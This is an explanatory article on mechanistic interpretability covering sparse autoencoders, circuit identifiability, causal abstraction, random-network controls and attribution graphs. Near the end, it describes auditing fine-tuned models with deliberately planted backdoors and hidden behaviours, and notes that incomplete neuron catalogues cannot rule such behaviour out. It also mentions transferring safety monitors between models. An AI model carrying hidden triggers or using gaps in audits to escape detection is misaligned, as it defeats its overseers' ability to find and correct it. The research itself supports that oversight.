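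These results are hard to apply to a language model. Calculating the spark of a large dictionary is impractical in general, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that whether autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet the conditions is poorly understood. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a uniqueness result for autoencoders themselves, but only for the extreme case in which almost every active input contains a single feature. Autoencoders for real models typically use dozens of entries per token.

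Curved features cause a more basic problem. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with three entries for a circle has a spark of at most 3, and the guarantee covers only one active entry at a time. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes the data came from a particular process. If a model's activations didn't, the theorems remain true but don't show that the learned list is the right one.

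### Whether test scores can choose

Without a proof, researchers compare dictionaries by how they score on practical tests. The standard collection of tests is SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked whether its scores distinguish better dictionaries from worse ones. Two of the tests switch off selected entries and measure whether this removes one concept while leaving others intact. With some settings, scores on these tests fell as an autoencoder trained, as if training made the dictionary worse.

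Chanin also used artificial data with 16,384 known features. One of these two tests, at its standard setting, gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. At other settings, its scores fell as the dictionaries matched the known features more closely.

Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as a text's language, from only a few dictionary entries. It did better on the artificial data, where its scores generally rose with dictionary quality. But the easiest version reached over 99% accuracy for almost every trained dictionary, although the average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

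The scores were least useful for close comparisons. Chanin trained four similar variants of one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly distinguishable from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The measures ranked very different autoencoders in moderately similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation fell to 0.08 for the four similar variants. Researchers can therefore use current scores to identify a poor dictionary, but not to choose reliably between two good ones.

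Less noisy tests would help, but their results would still depend on which concepts the tester picks. For example, a probe limited to one entry recognises "red" perfectly only with the list of six colours and shapes, and "red square" perfectly only with the list of nine combinations.

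## Why one behaviour yields several circuits and algorithms

Two researchers who agree on a list of parts can still disagree about how a model combines them. Whether evidence can settle the disagreement is a question of identifiability, a term from statistics. Suppose a shop sends out parcels that each contain one book and one notebook, and every parcel weighs 700 grams. The weights $b$ and $n$ then satisfy

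$$b + n = 700$$

If a parcel's contents, one book and one notebook, weigh 700 grams together, the book could weigh 500 grams and the notebook 200, or 400 and 300. Weighing more parcels with the same contents won't help, because each one gives the same equation, so the two weights are not identifiable from these data. Weighing two books and one notebook would determine both weights. If they weigh 1,200 grams, a book weighs 500. Knowing in advance that notebooks weigh 200 grams would also be enough.

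An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence by agreed standards. Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task as if it were always identifiable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual standards guarantee a single explanation.

### Two routes to an explanation

A mechanistic explanation names an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Researchers can start with either.

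Researchers can start by looking for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. The study of how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences took this route. The circuit's answers must match the whole model's, and the values that the algorithm computes must match those that researchers read off the activations.

If researchers start with the algorithm, they look for neurons that could correspond to each of its variables. They test the candidates with an interchange intervention, replacing the neurons' activations with those from another input, as Yavuz did. They then check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give if the corresponding variable were replaced in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the right result, with 1 being a perfect score.

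### Every explanation of a tiny network

A language model has far too many possible explanations to check, so Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logic functions such as XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly even with the rest of the network removed. These circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The team also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that matched it. They tried only two algorithms. Both fitted, with a combined 159 placements that had a perfect swap score.

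As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model does many things with the same weights, so it may have fewer explanations for each behaviour than its size suggests, but nobody has shown this.

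Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but could count the circuits in only part of it. They found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. A working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these circuits, so the full network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

### One case by hand

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see where extra interpretations come from:

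$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(A+B), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(A+B-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs $A$, $B$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This computes XOR. If we count any value above zero as "yes", $h_1$ stands for "at least one input is 1" and $h_2$ for "both are 1". The output neuron could be computing "at least one, and not both" or "exactly one of the two answers is yes". The two answers can only be no and no, yes and no, or yes and yes, and both rules turn these into 0, 1 and 0.

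The rules differ only when $h_1$ is off and $h_2$ is on, which no input can cause. But we can force this by setting $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 1. The output is then −2, which counts as no. The first rule predicts no and the second predicts yes, so the second is wrong.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of their circuits. The first two differ in just this way, on a combination that never occurs. Others come from the choice of cut-off between high and low activation. Each first-layer neuron in that circuit has three levels of activation, like $h_1$ here, so it can be interpreted as "not both" or as "neither" depending on where the researcher puts the cut-off.

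### When two descriptions conflict

Two descriptions of a network can differ without conflicting, as the two ways of writing an attention layer do. They conflict only if they predict different results for some intervention, such as forcing $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 1. Otherwise they describe the same computation in different terms or in different amounts of detail.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they involve different algorithms or different places in the network. This criterion is looser than the one used here, so some explanations they count as incompatible are compatible here. For another XOR network, they tried 56 formulas and found four that fitted, including "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation means yes or no, so no experiment could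 tell them apart.

The first formula also fitted in two places, because either of two neurons could represent "at least one". Swapping the activation of either neuron had the predicted effect, so each placement is correct about its own neuron. The two placements conflict only if each includes the claim that the other neuron doesn't matter, and then both are wrong.

Eighty-five circuits can each work alone without contradicting one another. A researcher who thinks the intact network relies on one of them has to predict what happens when the parts unique to that circuit are missing, because matching the network's answers doesn't test this. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, under which researchers must also justify leaving parts out, and they doubt that preferring the sparsest circuit would single out one explanation.

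Separately trained networks can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence of bits has contained an odd number of ones. The smallest group of units that carried the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Explanations that differ in this way can all be right because they describe different networks.

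### Circuits that only look specialised

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated a search for circuits in a language model and compared the results, using a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the sixth. The rule stayed the same, but the researchers drew the words from one of four bands, according to how common they were in the training data, or from a mixture of the bands.

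The search program tested the connections between attention heads and MLPs one at a time. It replaced what a connection carried with activations from a scrambled prompt and dropped the connection if the output barely changed. The program ran three times on each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five sets of words, producing 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to depend on how common the words were. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, this difference was small but statistically reliable, with an average overlap of 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Someone who compared only the circuit diagrams could conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

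If a model used different connections to copy rare and common words, the connections found only for rare words should help little with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by starting with the connections shared by all five sets of words and adding those specific to one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that set and by 0.73 on the others. In the smallest, the gains were 0.12 and 0.10. The added connections helped with copying in general, and the researchers call the misleading appearance of specialization "phantom specialization".

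The team got the same result when it replaced a model's internal state at the end of a prompt with the state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Even repeated searches within a band found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other runs' prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues think redundancy is the reason. When several connections could do the same job, the search has to drop some of them, and small differences between the prompts can determine which ones it keeps.

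A method that never detected a real difference would have produced the same results, so the team also tested the method on a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised answers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules. Most importantly, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

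This makes the negative result on copying much more convincing, and a smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the same models had a consistent result. But the search kept or dropped each connection for the whole prompt, so it could have missed specialisation at particular positions. The pretrained models were also all small and from one family.

Some differences between circuits are real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task can perform poorly on examples from another. Its method groups examples that the model seems to process alike and looks for a separate circuit in each group. In such cases, a single diagram for the task would combine several mechanisms.

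Two circuits can also look more or less alike depending on the size of their parts. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks even for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons vary from example to example within one task. A researcher could therefore find one shared mechanism or hundreds of separate ones just by changing the size of the parts. Testing each circuit on the other's examples is a better way to judge whether they differ than comparing their parts.

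### Matching an algorithm to a network

The swap test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), an algorithm describes a network if the two respond to interventions in the same way. To check this, researchers need what *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls an alignment. It assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network and gives a rule for reading the variable's value from the activations there.

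In the two-neuron network, we match "at least one" to $h_1$ and "both" to $h_2$. On the input (0, 1), $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. If we replace $h_2$ with its value on (1, 1), which is 1, the output becomes $1 - 2 = -1$, which means no. The algorithm also gives no when we change "both" to yes. Every other swap in this network matches too, so the score is 1.

A harder example is a psychology task in which someone sees two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Two diamonds and two smiling faces, for instance, get a yes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares two algorithms for this task. The first checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. The second checks the left pair, separately works out the answer from all four objects, and outputs that answer.

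If we know the values in one algorithm, we can calculate those in the other. For example, if the left pair matches and the answer is no, the right pair must be mismatched. But suppose we find the part of a network that represents whether the left pair matches, and change it from yes to no. The answer should flip if the network uses the first algorithm, but stay the same if it uses the second, because nothing in the second reads that part. This experiment can therefore show which algorithm correctly describes that part's role.

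Geiger and colleagues show that the second algorithm can still count as an implementation of the first if we allow more complicated interventions. To imitate a change to the left pair's result, we would also have to rewire the step that computes the answer. Whether two descriptions conflict can therefore depend on which interventions researchers treat as equivalent. Researchers need to specify the physical change before they compare predictions.

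A third algorithm checks the left pair, then computes the answer in one step from that result and the two objects on the right. It also implies that the answer will flip. This algorithm is compatible with the first and differs only in leaving out one variable.

### When any algorithm fits

Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not find the first algorithm in any set of neurons of a network trained on the pairs task, but did find it after rotating a layer's activations. In general, researchers apply an invertible function $\phi$ that splits the activations $h$ into a part $v$ for the variable and a remainder $u$. They replace $v$ with the value $v'$ from another input and convert back:

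$$\phi(h) = (v, u), \qquad h' = \phi^{-1}(v', u)$$

A rotation is a simple choice of $\phi$, but causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some limit on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task, so the test has no value. The proof assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that suitable activations in each layer can produce any answer, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, and that the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can.

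Roughly, the theorem holds because $\phi$ can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If each input produces a distinct activation, $\phi$ can identify the input from the activation and calculate the values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can map the new values to an activation that makes the network give the same answer as the algorithm, so the network only has to turn that activation into an output.

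This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues tried to align Pythia models with a simple algorithm for sentences like the Mary-and-John ones. The algorithm's single variable recorded which of the two names was repeated. With a neural network as $\phi$, the alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer $\phi$ gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage of training. With linear maps, alignment improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

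Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but it assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. The assumption has some support, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, but small recurrent networks are known to violate it.

Testing the map on new inputs is a more useful check. When Sutter and colleagues trained $\phi$ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the alignment failed. If the map had found a variable the model uses, it should have worked on the new names too.

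The test for conflict can't detect a bad alignment of this sort. Each algorithm has its own $\phi$, so changing a variable means a different physical change in the network for each one. Their predictions can therefore all be correct at once, and two descriptions can be compatible even if one contains almost no information about the network.

### Whether prediction and control are enough

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique. If it predicts what a model will do and helps people control it, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. That example supports the reply only when the explanations are translations of each other and so don't disagree.

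Critics of one alignment method argued that its interventions could activate pathways that are dormant in normal operation, so the resulting explanation might misrepresent how the model works. Defenders answered, among other things, that the explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. Both sides could be right, because an explanation might reliably predict the effects of an intervention but poorly describe what happens without one.

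How well the pragmatic reply works depends on what people want to predict. In the two-neuron network, the rule "exactly one of the two answers is yes" gives the right output for every input. People can safely use it to forecast outputs, but not to plan edits to the neurons.

Geiger and colleagues accept that an alignment which gives control is enough for a fixed set of inputs and outputs. But people have seen only a small sample of a model's behaviour, and they usually want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. An algorithm helps predict this only if the model follows the same steps in new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how models perform on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

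If explanations must also predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, the pragmatic standard is much stricter than it first appears. Explanations that agree on all the available tests may differ on those inputs, and researchers then need new experiments, like the parcel with two books, to choose between them.

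## Which facts about a whole network survive a change of method

World maps in different projections give Greenland very different sizes, but all of them show France bordering Spain. The border is a fact about the world, while the size on paper depends partly on how the mapmaker flattened the globe. Descriptions of a network also mix facts about the model with by-products of the method. Researchers can't separate the two by checking a description against the true list of parts, because nobody has that list. They can, however, put a summary of a whole model, whether it is a number, a list or a diagram, through five tests:

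1. Rewriting. The summary stays the same when someone rewrites the weights in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged for every input.
2. Stability. It comes out much the same when researchers repeat the analysis with another random seed or other texts.
3. Intervention. It predicts what happens when researchers change something inside the model.
4. Error. It comes with a measure of how much it gets wrong or leaves out.
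5. Control. The same method gives a clearly worse result where the structure in question is missing, for example in a network that has learned nothing.

### What a change of axes preserves

A label for one coordinate of the residual stream fails the rewriting test, since anyone can rotate the stream without affecting the model's behaviour. Lengths and angles in the stream pass it. A rotation $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, so

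$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry) = x^\top R^\top R\,y = x\cdot y$$

and dot products determine both lengths and angles. If two directions in the stream are 84 degrees apart, they are 84 degrees apart in every rotated version of the file.

Other places in a transformer allow more drastic rewriting. Between a head's value and output matrices, $M$ can be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches or skews the activations. If $x$ becomes $Mx$, a component that used to compute $w \cdot x$ has to switch from $w$ to $M^{-\top}w$:

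$$(M^{-\top}w)\cdot(Mx) = w^\top M^{-1}M\,x = w\cdot x$$

Multiplying a network's activations by an invertible matrix doesn't change the result of a readout that is adjusted to match. The rank of a matrix, the number of independent directions in its output, also stays the same, because an invertible matrix can't merge two directions into one. Lengths and angles can change.

Take a head that works on a stream of two numbers, with

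$$W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 3\\ 4 & 6\end{bmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose "athlete" has the stream (1, 0) and "managers" has (0, 1). Multiplying by $W_V$ leaves them as they are, at 90 degrees to each other. If the head gives all its attention to "athlete", it writes (2, 4), and if it gives all its attention to "managers", it writes (3, 6). Now replace $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with

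$$W_O M^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 4 & 2\end{bmatrix}$$

The two values become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart, but the head still writes (2, 4) and (3, 6) because the product of the output and value matrices is unchanged. A report that the head keeps the two nouns in unrelated directions would describe only how the weights are stored. The product has rank 1, so the head can write only along the direction (1, 2) in both versions. The query–key product also stays the same when the query and key matrices are rewritten in this way.

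The entries of these products still depend on the axes of the stream. We can remove this dependence too by multiplying the value–output product by one token's starting list on one side and another token's scoring direction on the other. This gives a single number for how strongly attending to the first token raises the score of the second, ignoring normalisation and later layers. A table of these numbers has rows and columns labelled by tokens, so we can read it without deciding what a coordinate means.

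### Hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart

Rewritten weight files are an example of a more general problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence supports a claim about a model's internals only up to an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. Researchers can still learn something definite if they choose a quantity that is the same throughout a class but differs between classes. In the example above, the rank of the value–output product is such a quantity, but the angle between the two values varies within the class, so no experiment on the head's outputs could reveal its "real" size.

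This is also why the list of tests needs a control. A quantity that is the same for every network, trained or random, would pass the rewriting test but give us no information about any particular network.

The size of a class depends on what researchers can do. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but holding a magnet near them reveals the difference. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts researchers use, the analysis can recover only a blend of the two.

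### What simple probes can recover

Suppose two models give every possible next token the same score on every input. Their earlier layers may have nothing in common, but each model ends by multiplying a final list of numbers by a matrix that scores the vocabulary. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, worked out what this implies about the two final lists. Call them $h$ and $h_*$, and the matrices $U$ and $U_*$. Identical scores mean that

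$$U_* h_* = U h$$

If both lists have $d$ numbers, both matrices have rank $d$, and the lists for different inputs cover all $d$ dimensions, then some matrix $U_*^{+}$ undoes $U_*$, and

$$h_* = (U_*^{+}U)\,h$$

The matrix in brackets is invertible, so each list can be converted into the other. If the models also add a learned constant to each token's score, the lists can also differ by a fixed shift. Lee and Kondor proved an approximate version of this result for models whose outputs only nearly agree.

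Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, to test whether a model represents a property. By this theorem, if a linear probe can detect a property in one model's final list, a linear probe can detect it equally well in the other's. A claim that one coordinate is enough to detect the property doesn't carry over. With the matrix $M$ from the attention example, a probe that read only the first coordinate before the change would afterward have to read the first coordinate minus the second.

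Lee and Kondor also asked in which families of probes every member has an exact counterpart in the same family after any of these changes of axes. They required a family to have limited capacity, because a sufficiently flexible probe could learn the task by itself. Only polynomials up to a fixed degree qualify. Linear probes have degree 1, and probes of degree 2 can also multiply coordinates together. On a task about agreement between tokens, a simple degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points across several sizes of Pythia. The score was the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a property.

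Final lists of different lengths can't match exactly, so Lee and Kondor compare only what a chosen set of probes can detect. One model's list might have three numbers, with two probes that read the first two. Changing the third number doesn't affect the probes, so we can treat activations that differ only there as the same. Another model might have five numbers and two probes that give the same scores as the first pair on every input. Once we ignore everything the probes can't detect, two dimensions remain in each model, and we can use the scores to match them. Lee and Kondor used this method to move safety monitors from Qwen 7B to Mistral 7B without labelled examples for Mistral. The method also shows when the shared probes miss information that a monitor needs.

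These facts about a whole model hold even when the model changes, but they are narrow. The exact theorem applies to the last layer and does not determine the computation before it. The space that two models share contains only what the chosen probes measure, so the models could match on all of it and still work quite differently.

### Other seeds and other texts

Part of a dictionary can pass the stability test. Gerasimov and colleagues found some GPT-2 entries again in nearly every run, and a list of only those entries would hardly depend on the autoencoder's seed. The complete dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained for Llama 3 8B fail the test, because most of their entries had no match in a second run.

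Retraining the model itself from a new seed is a harder test. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens across GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. Only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had close counterparts in the other models. Given Yamins and Nayebi's theorem on matching neurons, the low figure suggests either that the theorem's conditions don't hold for GPT-2 or that the task strictly requires few of its neurons.

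A catalogue of one model's neurons could be entirely accurate even if it doesn't carry over to a retrained model. It has to carry over only if someone presents it as a fact about the architecture or the training data.

### Predictions and errors

The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues produced for neurons did fairly well on the intervention test, since activations simulated from a description repaired most of the damage from switching the neuron off. Short labels for dictionary entries can fail the same test badly. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic examined features that might help a model answer "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three features seemed related to blue, judging by the output words they favoured, but they differed in which texts activated them and how they affected later features. The researchers also collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking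 descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the response to a given prompt when they reversed its sign.

People can also claim too much from an intervention that works. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from them, but the model may not use that information. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that got around its safety training. Answering that requires an assumption about what else stays fixed. The two results also don't justify claiming to have found "the" refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might have the same effect.

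In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. The exact share deserves little weight because it depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

Turner, Wu and Batson's list of connections in a one-layer model passes the error test because they measured how much the loss rose when they left connections out. A count alone, such as Amodei's figure for the number of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, fails the test because it doesn't show what the features leave unexplained.

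Even a stated error can mislead if the baseline is too weak. A common score for autoencoders takes the rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations and divides it by the rise when zeros replace them. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and reaches 11 with zeros. The score is then only $0.2/8$, or 2.5%, even though the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on a typical prediction, since $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$.

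### A network that has learned nothing

The most revealing control so far is a transformer with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies in which they had replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original. Other versions kept the trained vectors that represent tokens and randomised the rest, or used Pythia's weights from before training.

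The team sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each entry from examples of text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a set of passages activated the entry. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped.

Heap and colleagues included a case that ought to fail, to check that the test didn't give everything a high score. They fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a word never had the same representation twice, and the descriptions scored close to chance. The test can therefore detect a lack of structure, but the structure that leads to high scores is largely present before training begins.

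One likely reason is that text itself is full of sparse, recognisable events, such as the appearance of a particular word. A random network can preserve enough information about which word it received for an autoencoder to recover it. An entry that is active only on the word "sapphire" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything about gems. Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks might create some of the sparse structure themselves, but did not settle the question. In the smallest Pythia models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random networks in a one-layer transformer, so the problem may be worse in the larger models that people most want to understand.

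An average score can thus be high because an autoencoder found thousands of single-word entries, and it gives no information about the few that reflect something the model learned. Heap and colleagues accept that some entries from trained models clearly reflect learned computation. Their result undermines the average as evidence for those entries, but doesn't show that the entries are illusions.

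A measure of how widely an entry's activity spreads over different tokens did separate the networks. If a share $p_t$ of the activity falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

An entry active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if entries there respond to more abstract properties. In the random networks, entries kept responding to only one or a few tokens.

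Entropy passes this control but would fail the other one on its own. It was high throughout for the model that received noise, because activity with no pattern also spreads over many tokens. An entry is better evidence of something learned if it responds to many different tokens and a short description still predicts when it will be active.

### What a partial catalogue is good for

No published catalogue of a large model's parts passes all five tests, but many uses don't require one that does. Joshi and colleagues distinguish tasks by how precisely researchers have to identify a feature. To sort texts into two classes, researchers need to know the activations only up to an invertible change of axes and a shift, because these don't affect whether a flat boundary can separate the classes. Steering a model, which means changing its activations to influence its behaviour, may require only the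 right group of directions. Editing an individual piece of knowledge requires the individual directions within that group.

Neurons can be catalogued without a second network or labelled examples. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether such a catalogue was useful for safety work on models with downloadable weights. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words they made more likely.

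The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine information from the whole layer and learn precisely how to separate harmful text from harmless text. But people may have no labelled examples of a new kind of harm, and then the alternative to the catalogue is keyword search.

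The neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering. This fits the view, which Shone and Dunlap set out in the companion study, that a neuron is a ready-made steering vector. Success at steering doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour through that neuron, and the vector might affect other things too.

The most promising use is in auditing, where someone searches a model for behaviour that its training may have hidden. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one given further training) with the same neuron in the original. They used models with deliberately planted problems. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.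 Fine-tuning tended to reuse functions that neurons had acquired in the original training, so neuron labels made for the original model could still be useful.

An incomplete catalogue can still be useful to an auditor, because one informative neuron may be enough to start an investigation. Suppose a hidden behaviour involves 20 neurons and a catalogue labels a random 10% of the model's neurons. The chance that it labels at least one of the 20 is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The chance that it labels all of them is about 1 in $10^{20}$. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious therefore can't conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour, especially since the unlabelled neurons are unlikely to be a random sample and will often be the ones that were hardest to describe.

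## Summaries made for one input or one question

A catalogue of parts has to describe what each part does in every situation. Explaining what a model does on a single prompt is easier, because every attention share and activation has one definite value and almost all the entries in a large feature dictionary are inactive. Golden held those values fixed and wrote a whole model as a few matrices, but a matrix with millions of entries is no easier to read than the weight file. Attribution graphs also hold values fixed, but they divide the computation into steps that people can name.

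### Building a graph of one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, made such graphs for two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They began by training a transcoder, which can stand in for an MLP because it predicts the MLP's output from its input. In their version, called a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

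$$a^{k} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{k}\,x^{k}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^k$ is the stream at layer $k$, $a^k$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active on a typical token.

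Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test cases excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so they were fairly hard. Still, a replacement that chooses a different token half the time can't explain a particular answer.

Ameisen and colleagues corrected the replacement model separately for each prompt. They measured the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's at every layer and token, and added it back as a constant, which the graph shows as an error node. They also froze the attention shares and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. By construction, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

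With these values frozen, one feature influences another in proportion to its strength. The line from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ depends on the weights and the frozen attention shares. The lines into a feature add up to its input. For example, a "Texas" feature might receive 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error node, for a total input of 3. The researchers can then ask where the 3 from "Dallas" came from. They can't do the same for the error node, because it has no incoming lines.

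### Making the graph readable

Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the answer along all paths and keeps the most influential nodes. It typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one in 500 of the lines. For a prompt that asked for the acronym of an invented security group, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph to four different sizes:

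| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for, counting removed nodes as error. Even for one short prompt, a graph small enough to fit comfortably on a page leaves out about 40% of that input.

A stricter score counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node. It is lower than the completeness score because the explained fractions of successive steps multiply, so if each of two steps is 80% explained, the chain is 64% explained. For an ordinary sentence about telephone interviews with examiners, the unpruned graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 on the stricter measure.

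Researchers do the last simplification by hand. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merged the three features into one box. In a prompt about digital cameras, the differences between the features might matter, so merging them could be a mistake. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this grouping but found no method that worked for all their cases.

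### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, "capital" features activated features for saying a capital, and both steps fed into features for saying "Austin".

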